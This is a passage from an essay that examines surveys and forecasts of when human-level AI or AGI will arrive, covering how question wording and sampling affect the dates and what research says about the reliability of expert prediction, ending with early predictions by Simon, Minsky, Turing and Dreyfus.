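| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, typical human level | 2040 |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and cheaper | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 (17%) | Every task, better and cheaper | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task, better and cheaper | 2047 |
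| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Same survey | Every occupation, better and cheaper | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the last two. AI Impacts also invited researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, which might have brought in more optimistic people. But researchers from the original two venues gave much the same answers as everyone else that year, so the shift looks like a real change of opinion.

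Katja Grace, who leads these surveys, ran a fourth in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) that its results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by May 2026. The 2047 figure is three years old, and the respondents had not seen any of the models released since.

It also hides a great deal of disagreement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the individual answers from 2023, combining the questions about tasks and occupations. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

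### Two questions, 69 years apart

The question that produced 2116 was about full automation of labor, which covers every occupation. Again, respondents were supposed to consider only feasibility.

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than a surgeon, they can do the job. Full automation of occupations should therefore become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and its probability should be at least as high in every year. Respondents instead put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and the gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022. Different random subsets of the sample answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but the two groups should have had roughly the same opinions.

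Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who expected a war or a collapse in funding had a reason to give a later date for full automation. The lead-up also differed. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just spent a minute picturing the most stubborn job in the economy will probably give a later date than someone who has read the phrase "every task" and moved on. (The jobs they named fell most often under "computer and mathematical", which is their own line of work.)

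In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two ways respondents may have misread the questions. They may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but forgotten it when thinking about tasks. Or they may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports another survey, of people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50. On these forecasts, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as reaching 90%. A gap of several decades between forecasts for "every task" and "all occupations" is less surprising if some people read "every task" as nearly every task, while "all occupations" made others think of the final 1%.

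Adamczewski argues that the questions about HLMI and full automation are versions of one question, and he pools the answers to get a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. These dates depend on his use of the median of the respondents' probabilities, where Grace and colleagues had used the mean, and he has very little confidence that his method is better. Even so, pooling makes selective quotation harder. He looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. This may be why the 2047 date for HLMI is much better known than the 2116 date for full automation.

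### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asked its question in two forms. It asked half the respondents in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The two forms of the question should produce the same curve, since both ask for points on it. But when respondents were asked for a year, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years away (2043), according to Adamczewski's table of the raw replies. When they were asked for a probability, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years (2063).

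Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. This gave 17 years (2040) for one half of the sample and 34 years (2057) for the other. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two halves with equal weight, so it matches neither half's result.

Nobody knows which form is more accurate. One possible explanation for the difference is that people given a list of 10, 20 and 40 years see it as a sensible range and spread their probabilities across it, whereas people asked for the year of a 10% chance feel pushed to name a close one. The effect of the question form is larger than the thirteen-year shift between surveys. The shift is better supported, because AI Impacts used both forms in both years. Even the half of the 2023 sample whose question form produced later dates put HLMI slightly nearer than the whole 2022 sample had.

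### What the LEAP panel expects

The most recent large set of answers comes from LEAP, whose experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them for the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year this will happen, assuming it does. AGI means the commercial system described earlier, which beats 90th-percentile professionals at desk work.

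The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If agreement happens, the median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 date only applies if AGI is recognized this century. To remove the condition, multiply each probability by 0.8:

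| By | If recognized before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts therefore think it more likely than not that AGI will still be unrecognized in 2050. The overall chance is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so if the probability rises evenly between those years, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives an overall chance of 40% by 2047.

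These conversions are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 may come from different people. In a hypothetical panel of three, Ruth gives AGI a 100% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 30% chance of arriving by 2050. Sam's answers are 80% and 90%, and Tess's are 40% and 50%. The median answers, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the panelists' individual overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 30%. Other answers could make the product too low instead. The error disappears if ranking people by their confidence that AGI will come gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. That is probably somewhat true of the real panel, so 40% is a reasonable estimate, though not one precise to within a few percentage points.

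LEAP's date is surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts result. Its definition excludes physical work, requires only 90% of the tasks in each job, and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person, so in those respects it is much easier to meet than "every task better and more cheaply". Its respondents had also seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. But the system has to beat very good professionals, be on sale, and convince half the panel. These requirements may explain some of the gap, but LEAP's experts could also be more cautious.

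The same experts expect AI to matter a great deal before then. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them where AI will rank in 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technological importance, on which electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. On average, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will at least rival agriculture by 2040, compared with about a 20% chance that the panel will have recognized AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that many panelists think AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

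LEAP has the advantage of surveying the same people more than once. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the question about importance nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The change of mind was real but modest, since about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

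### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

An earlier LEAP result led to a dispute about what the panel had said. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 when offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

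A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. An expert would answer 23% if she were certain that 23 in every 100 panelists would choose "rapid", but she might also answer 23% if she saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose it. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, adds that even the probability of a majority vote for "rapid" would differ from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the majority will vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her probability of a majority vote for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

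Some respondents probably answered the simpler question they thought they had seen. At least one superforecaster admitted to doing so, and the scenarios ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. The institute corrected the report's wording. Its researchers defended the design, saying that a later vote lets them score the forecasts, whereas people could argue forever about whether progress was rapid. They also said the error hardly affects the report's main findings, each of which has other support, and titotal accepts that this is fair.

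Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objects to the survey's answer choices, and rewording the report can't fix those. Even the slow scenario has household robots loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, which Bouchard considers very optimistic, and respondents could not choose "none of these". If the lowest option on a list is already high, people may shift their answers upward.

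The 2026 question about AGI avoids the worst of this problem because it asks directly for a probability. But experts are still estimating how a panel will vote, so an expert who distrusts the panel's judgment could give a number quite far from her own belief about AGI.

### How many say "never"

At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research, 50 of the 123 people who voted on the question (41%) said that machines would never simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". That is by far the highest share answering "never" in any of these polls. Another 41% chose "more than 50 years". Müller and Bostrom, who published the results, show that "never" was one of five answers offered. The wording may have led more people to choose it, since "every other aspect" could include emotion or consciousness.

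Their own questionnaire had a "never" box beside each of the three probabilities. Two people (1.2%) ticked it for a 10% chance of HLMI, seven (4.1%) for a 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. Even someone who thinks HLMI has an 85% chance of arriving eventually would tick "never" for 90%, because their estimate never gets that high. Only the two people who ticked it for 10% hold a view close to a literal "never".

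But on the first page of the same questionnaire, 17.8% had ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". That is about 30 people, so nearly all of them must have later named a year for a 10% chance or left the question blank. Apparently, some people agree with a sweeping statement on a list but don't stand by it when they have to give numbers.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so their median date of 2075 for a 90% chance covers at most 142 of the 170 respondents. If the other 28 answers were counted as later than any date, the middle respondent would be at about the 60th percentile of those who named a year, and the median would be later than 2075.

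AI Impacts offered no "never" box. Its respondents typed a number of years, though a few typed "never" or "infinity" anyway. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100,000,000 years, so we can estimate their share from the mean. In Adamczewski's table, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is 457,000 years. Ordinary answers add almost nothing to a mean that large, so about 0.5% of the replies (457,000 / 100,000,000) must have been "never". For a 50% chance, the mean is 1,310 years. Only about 860 people received this form of the question, so a single "never" would have pushed the mean above 100,000 years, which means nobody gave that answer. For full automation of labor, the same calculation gives about 0.5%, 0.8% and 1% at the three probability levels.

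At the 90% level, 16.5% of respondents answered "never" when the survey had a box for it, and about 0.5% did when it had none. The surveys also differed in other ways, since Müller and Bostrom had invited a philosophical audience that was often critical of AI, and AI had progressed for a decade between the surveys. But people may also hesitate to type "never" into a space meant for a number. The half of the AI Impacts sample that gave probabilities couldn't answer "never", because a 0% chance within 40 years is compatible with success in year 41.

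In the Cybernews survey that Playtech reported, 3.9% of the 103 researchers answered that nobody can build AGI. LEAP doesn't offer "never" as an answer. Its median expert leaves a 20% chance that AGI never comes, comes after 2100, or comes without the panel recognizing it.

People who want to show that experts doubt AGI often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. This answer is only about one method, so respondents who gave it could still disagree widely about whether AGI will come soon. Suppose two of them each give scaling alone a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2040. If one thinks new methods have a 60% chance of producing it by then if scaling fails, her total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%. If the other gives new methods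 only a 5% chance, his total is 14.5%.

People who think new methods are necessary do not necessarily expect HLMI later. About a third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought that methods "currently completely unknown" would be among the main contributors to HLMI, but Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between respondents' answers about methods and the dates they gave. The AAAI result is evidence against one argument for "soon", that laboratories need only build larger versions of what they had in 2025, but it provides very little evidence about whether they will find other methods.

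### Who answers

The people most interested in AGI were also the most likely to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. About 65% of those invited from the AGI conferences replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts by citations, while 72 came from the AGI conferences and might be expected to favor early dates. The AGI conference group's median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, only ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' median of 2050.

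Sceptics can also exclude themselves from a survey by declining to answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticized AI research for decades, told the organizers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied. The three who answered gave no sign that the missing respondents expected later dates, but they were too few to rule it out.

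AI Impacts has done more to get a representative sample. It wrote to every author it could find, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid people to take part. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to reply as the average, according to Grace, and they expected HLMI about eleven years sooner than the others. A sample that fully represented them would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

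Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that people with an ideological stake did not dominate the sample, which seems right. It also means most of the dates behind the 2047 figure came from people who hadn't thought much about the subject.

Experts' expectations also vary by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. Laboratory staff see unreleased models and have money and careers at stake, so the difference could reflect better information or wishful thinking. A survey's result will depend partly on how many people from each group it includes.

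Hobbyist AI forecasters give much earlier dates than most researchers. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a public survey that drew 421 people around the start of 2025. Their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The definition leaves out manual work, which explains some of the gap from 2047, but the respondents were also people who had volunteered to predict benchmark scores.

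Metaculus draws a similar crowd, and its median has moved much further than the HLMI date in the AI Impacts surveys. In 2020 its median for AGI was about 50 years away, around 2070. By 2025 it was roughly five years away, even for questions that require robotics, Sarma and colleagues report. Grace and colleagues give the median as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts on any day, so its median can shift in response to a new model long before the next academic survey goes out. But its membership also changes, and the median may have fallen partly because people who already expected early dates joined.

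## Does expertise in AI make someone good at predicting its arrival?

Understanding how an AI system works doesn't necessarily help anyone predict when a better one will arrive. AI researchers know far more about neural networks than most people who post forecasts on Metaculus, but that may not make their dates more accurate. The finance professor John Cochrane made this point about his own field in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). He wrote that asking the average economist whether unemployment will fall next quarter is about as useless as asking someone who studies the physics of tornadoes whether it will rain at the weekend.

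Cochrane thinks economists are fairly good at conditional questions, such as what a tariff would do to prices. They once hoped that understanding the structure of the economy would also help them forecast its future, but their big structural models predicted no better than simple correlations because too many other shocks intervene. Similarly, an AI researcher can give a well-informed answer about what would happen if a laboratory trained the same model on ten times as much data. But whether AGI arrives by 2035 also depends on how much money investors provide, whether a war cuts off the supply of chips, and what other people discover, and the researcher may have no special knowledge of any of these.

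### When expert judgment is reliable

Psychologists used to disagree about whether experts were competent. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the psychologists had been studying different tasks. Those who found experts biased had mostly looked at fields that deal with behavior, such as clinical psychology, while those who found experts impressive had looked at fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. In his theory, competence requires a suitable task as well as knowledge and skill.

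*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) summarizes Shanteau's 1992 review of expert performance in different professions. Astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges showed expertise. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others.

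Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree. Klein had spent much of his career studying skilled intuition, including that of fire commanders who notice signs that a house is about to collapse. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. They ended up agreeing that intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular enough to contain clues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues.

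A nurse who cares for newborn babies can meet both conditions. Infected babies show early signs, and a nurse who sees many babies learns which ones were ill, so some nurses can detect an infection before a blood test does. A stock trader gets plenty of practice but lacks a regular environment. If public information reliably showed that a stock would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Neither can judge an intuition by how confident they feel, because people have no inner signal that separates good intuitions from bad ones.

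### How AGI forecasting measures up

Armstrong and Sotala drew ten features of suitable tasks from this research and applied them to AI timelines in 2012. They found only one clear advantage, which is that people expect such forecasts to contain some errors. By late 2026 the picture is a little better, though mostly because of partial improvements:

| Feature that helps experts | Does dating AGI have it? |
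|---|---|
| The subject holds still | No. Models, methods and budgets change within months |
| The judgment concerns things, not behavior | Partly. Machines are things, but investors and governments affect the date |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | No. They dispute whether AGI already exists |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Partly. Computing power follows trends, but discoveries may not |
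| People expect some errors | Yes |
| The task repeats | No. AGI arrives for the first time only once |
| Feedback is available | Not until AGI arrives or a deadline passes |
| Objective analysis is possible | Partly. Forecasters can measure past progress, but not the distance left |
| The problem breaks into parts | Partly. Chips, money and methods are separable, but the list may be incomplete |
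| Decision aids are common | Partly. Forecasting models exist, but none has a record of dating AGI |

The lack of feedback is probably the most serious problem. Experts perform much worse when feedback is late or absent, and someone who predicted in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2030 still doesn't know, 36 years later, whether their method was any good.

Short-term forecasts about AI get much more feedback now than they did in 2012. Laboratories release new models every few months, and testers publish the scores. Sarma and colleagues note that models often max out a leading test within two years of the test's release. A researcher who forecasts next summer's scores will soon learn whether the forecast was right, and can then try again with the next model. Kahneman and Klein say that people need repetition and feedback to develop expert judgment, so AI researchers may well become good at this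 kind of forecast.

AI researchers who are good at predicting short-term results aren't necessarily good at predicting when AGI will arrive. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some tasks in their field but not at others that look similar. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Financial analysts may be able to tell whether a firm will do well commercially, but not whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman adds that good feedback on short-term tasks can make people overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback on their failures comes late and is hard to interpret. A researcher who correctly predicted the last five test results has good reason to be confident about the sixth, but may be just as confident, without good reason, that AGI will arrive in 2032.

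Feedback can also mislead when a prediction helps bring about the outcome. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Similarly, the head of an AI company who forecasts a breakthrough can use the forecast to raise money to fund it. If the breakthrough then comes on time, this is weaker evidence of foresight than an outsider's correct forecast would be.

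### Steady effort and unknown ideas

How predictable AGI is depends partly on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from a lot of hard work and money, from "insight", progress that needs a new and unexpected idea. People are quite good at forecasting grind. Video games take a good deal of creativity to make, and they usually come out later than promised, but seldom absurdly later. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is a larger example, because it averages the efforts of many engineers. Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala noted in 2012 that mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture, even though they knew exactly what they were looking for.

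A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI needs 100 modest improvements, and researchers make an average of ten a year at random times. The expected wait is ten years, and there is an 80% chance that it will last between 8.7 and 11.3 years, because the lucky and unlucky years largely cancel out. Now suppose AGI needs a single idea, which is equally likely to occur to someone at any moment and takes ten years on average. The chance that nobody has found it after t years is

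P(still missing) = e^(−t/10),

so the 80% range runs from about one year to 23 years. The average wait is the same in both cases, but in the second the forecaster can say hardly anything useful about the date. If ten years pass without the idea, the expected wait is still ten years.

Forecasting from the average rate of advances assumes that somebody knows that rate. If human-level AI requires many modest improvements, researchers can estimate the rate by counting how many they made last year. But if it depends on a single missing idea, they can't estimate the rate this way, because the count stays at zero until someone has the idea.

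*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* makes the best case for optimism about forecasting. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular over long periods, and so has AI's progress in games and image recognition. From the first calculation, we would expect this regularity if many ideas contribute and none is indispensable. It is less reassuring if AI lacks one particular ability. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on the psychometric test described earlier, and its rising mathematics scores would not have shown when someone would fix that.

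AI researchers' knowledge is useful for prediction because they are better placed than outsiders to say whether anything essential is missing, but they disagree about whether it is. About half of those in the Cybernews survey thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so they were predicting when someone would have an idea that nobody had yet had. Armstrong and Sotala accept an extrapolated date only from someone who has first made a good case that only hard work remains. In 2012, many people who expected AI as soon as computers matched some measure of the brain had not made that case.

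### Tetlock's study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years, ending in 2003, testing whether expertise helps people forecast politics and economics. He recruited 284 experts from government, universities, business and journalism. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). The outcomes might be that a government would lose strength, hold steady or gain strength at the next election. Gardner and Tetlock count some 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the number above 82,000, probably because it counts the probability given to each of the three outcomes separately.

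Tetlock compared the experts with a baseline that gave each outcome a one-third chance. The average expert did only slightly better than this baseline, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Elaborate statistical models did best, explaining 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best people struggled to explain more than 20%, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*.

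Expertise had some value, since students at Berkeley did far worse than the experts. But Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge beyond about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper adds little to accuracy. Education, years of experience and access to secret information made no significant difference among the experts, and the famous ones did slightly worse.

Tetlock (2005) concludes in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book on the study, that how experts think matters far more than what they think. He describes two styles of thinking, using names borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere with great confidence. "Foxes" know many little things, combine ideas from different sources and often say "however". On Tetlock's accuracy scale, where the average expert scores 0 and the chimpanzee −0.01,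 foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025. Foxes also changed their minds more readily. When events surprised them, they moved their beliefs 59% as far as the laws of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse, perhaps because they had more material there to defend their big idea. These opposite effects may explain why, as Collins reports, working in their own field made no difference for experts as a whole.

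Tetlock's foxes overestimated the probability of detailed scenarios, which matters for AGI because forecasters often tell detailed stories about how it will come. Tetlock asked some experts about the possible breakup of Canada, first as a simple question and then as a set of detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The scenario probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% for the experts overall and 209% for the foxes. Each scenario sounded plausible by itself, and foxes were more prone to the error because they were good at imagining other possibilities.

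Cochrane defends the hedgehogs because he thinks conditional questions require a few firm principles, and that an economist who mixes every available perspective ends up muddled. He may be right, but whether AGI will arrive by 2035 is an unconditional question. A single-minded belief that scaling will succeed, or that it will fail, might help a researcher do excellent work but lead them to a poor forecast of when AGI will arrive.

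### Is technology easier to forecast than politics?

Tetlock's experts were forecasting elections, wars and economic growth, so his results may not apply to AI. The economist Bryan Caplan objects, as Collins reports, that even the political test was harsh on experts, because the questions were hard and the limited choice of answers helped random guessing by excluding absurd forecasts, such as an economy growing by a million percent. The experts were also filling in a survey with little at stake. These objections don't explain why the experts did worse than a rule of always predicting "more of the same", since the rule was tested on the same questions.

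A stronger objection is that technology may be more regular than politics. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is impossible, and they ask us to imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The 20th century would have been very different, but nobody can say how. Armstrong and Sotala report a similar exercise in which Moore's law turned out to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. If any one engineer had been missing, chips would probably still have improved at about the same pace. An AGI timeline falls between the two, because it depends both on better chips and on what a few governments and companies decide to do.

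Tetlock's original study also provides little evidence about forecasts for very distant dates. Open Philanthropy points out that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, but there is now one good test. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for five, ten and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

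Tetlock and colleagues found that the nuclear specialists' lead over the generalists grew on longer-range forecasts. On the 25-year forecasts, the specialists scored 0.97 for accuracy and the generalists 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. According to an earlier version of the study, accuracy fell faster as the forecasts reached further ahead on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage.

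This is the most encouraging evidence for trusting AI researchers about distant dates, because building a bomb, like building AGI, takes a large technical programme that specialists can watch. But a nuclear specialist could score well by ranking many countries correctly without getting any date right, and AGI has no comparable set of cases to rank. The study also deliberately chose things that change slowly, whereas AI changes quickly.

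### AI experts against superforecasters

A more direct test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They spent June to October forecasting threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and trying to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025.

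Overall, superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public. On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve:

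| Achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in July 2025. The experts had thought this nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had, a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in the experts' favor. The four results aren't independent evidence for the experts' view of AI, because language models improved faster than either group expected, and this raised all four scores. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but the real ratio is much closer to 4 than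 to 65.

The results on climate technology suggest another reason for caution. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also made the larger error about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only on AI. Perhaps AI experts understood something that superforecasters missed, or perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about technology and AI happened to be a field where optimism was correct. Four related AI questions are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

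Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, in which mechanical rules beat professionals in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8. Rules do well where clues are weak because they use the clues consistently. But building a good rule requires a body of similar past cases and a reliable measure of the outcome, and AGI has neither. Continuing a trend can predict next year's test score, but it doesn't show which score would amount to AGI.

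The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust. The estimates were about catastrophe, not when AGI would arrive, and 38 questions may be too few to identify the best forecasters. For now, though, nobody can settle the argument by showing that the good forecasters are all on one side.

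One question closer to AGI itself is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. Superforecasters have no long record on questions with such distant deadlines. They earned their name in a tournament whose questions generally looked between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

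### Which expertise each part of a timeline needs

Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Such a forecast requires several kinds of expertise. One is knowledge of what the jobs consist of, and an actuary knows more about actuarial work than any AI researcher does. Another is knowledge of what current systems get wrong and whether the methods now in development are likely to fix it. AI researchers have their clearest advantage here, especially those who have seen unreleased models.

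The supply of chips, electricity and money depends mostly on steady effort. Engineers and financial analysts in those industries know the limits, and anyone who expects supply to depart from the trend should have a specific reason. If AGI also needs an unknown idea, AI researchers can describe what is missing, but neither they nor anyone else has shown skill at predicting when such ideas will be found. An honest forecast therefore has to cover a wide range of years.

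Turning all this into a forecast such as "50% by 2034" takes practice with probabilities, which superforecasters have and most AI researchers don't. It also takes some knowledge of AI, as the olympiad forecasts showed. Predicting when AI will eliminate jobs or raise productivity takes expertise in economics as well.

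## How have past predictions about AI turned out?

Everyone who predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the 20th century was wrong. People who named specific things computers couldn't do have often been wrong too. Many of the famous mistakes came from people who knew the field well.

### Early optimists and sceptics

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, wrote in the journal *Operations Research* that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". They also predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" in the same period. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost thirty years late. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work" that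 a man can do.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved "within a generation". Three years later, an article by Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Armstrong and Sotala cite the article as an example of the view that AI was imminent.

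Simon and Newell had some reason for their confidence. In 1956 their program Logic Theorist proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Proving theorems is hard for people, so it was natural to expect that machines would soon do work people find easier. But in 1985 no machine could do the work of a cleaner or a secretary.

Alan Turing did better by predicting something narrower. In 1950 he estimated that by 2000 a machine would pass his test about 30% of the time. In 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so he was right about what machines would be able to do, but his date was perhaps 25 years too early.

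The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND, where he wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later, the program Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus replied that he had only been describing the programs of 1965, which was true. He was also right to doubt Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. But he had argued too that counting out moves can't replace the intuitive grasp of the board that strong players rely on, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions a second.

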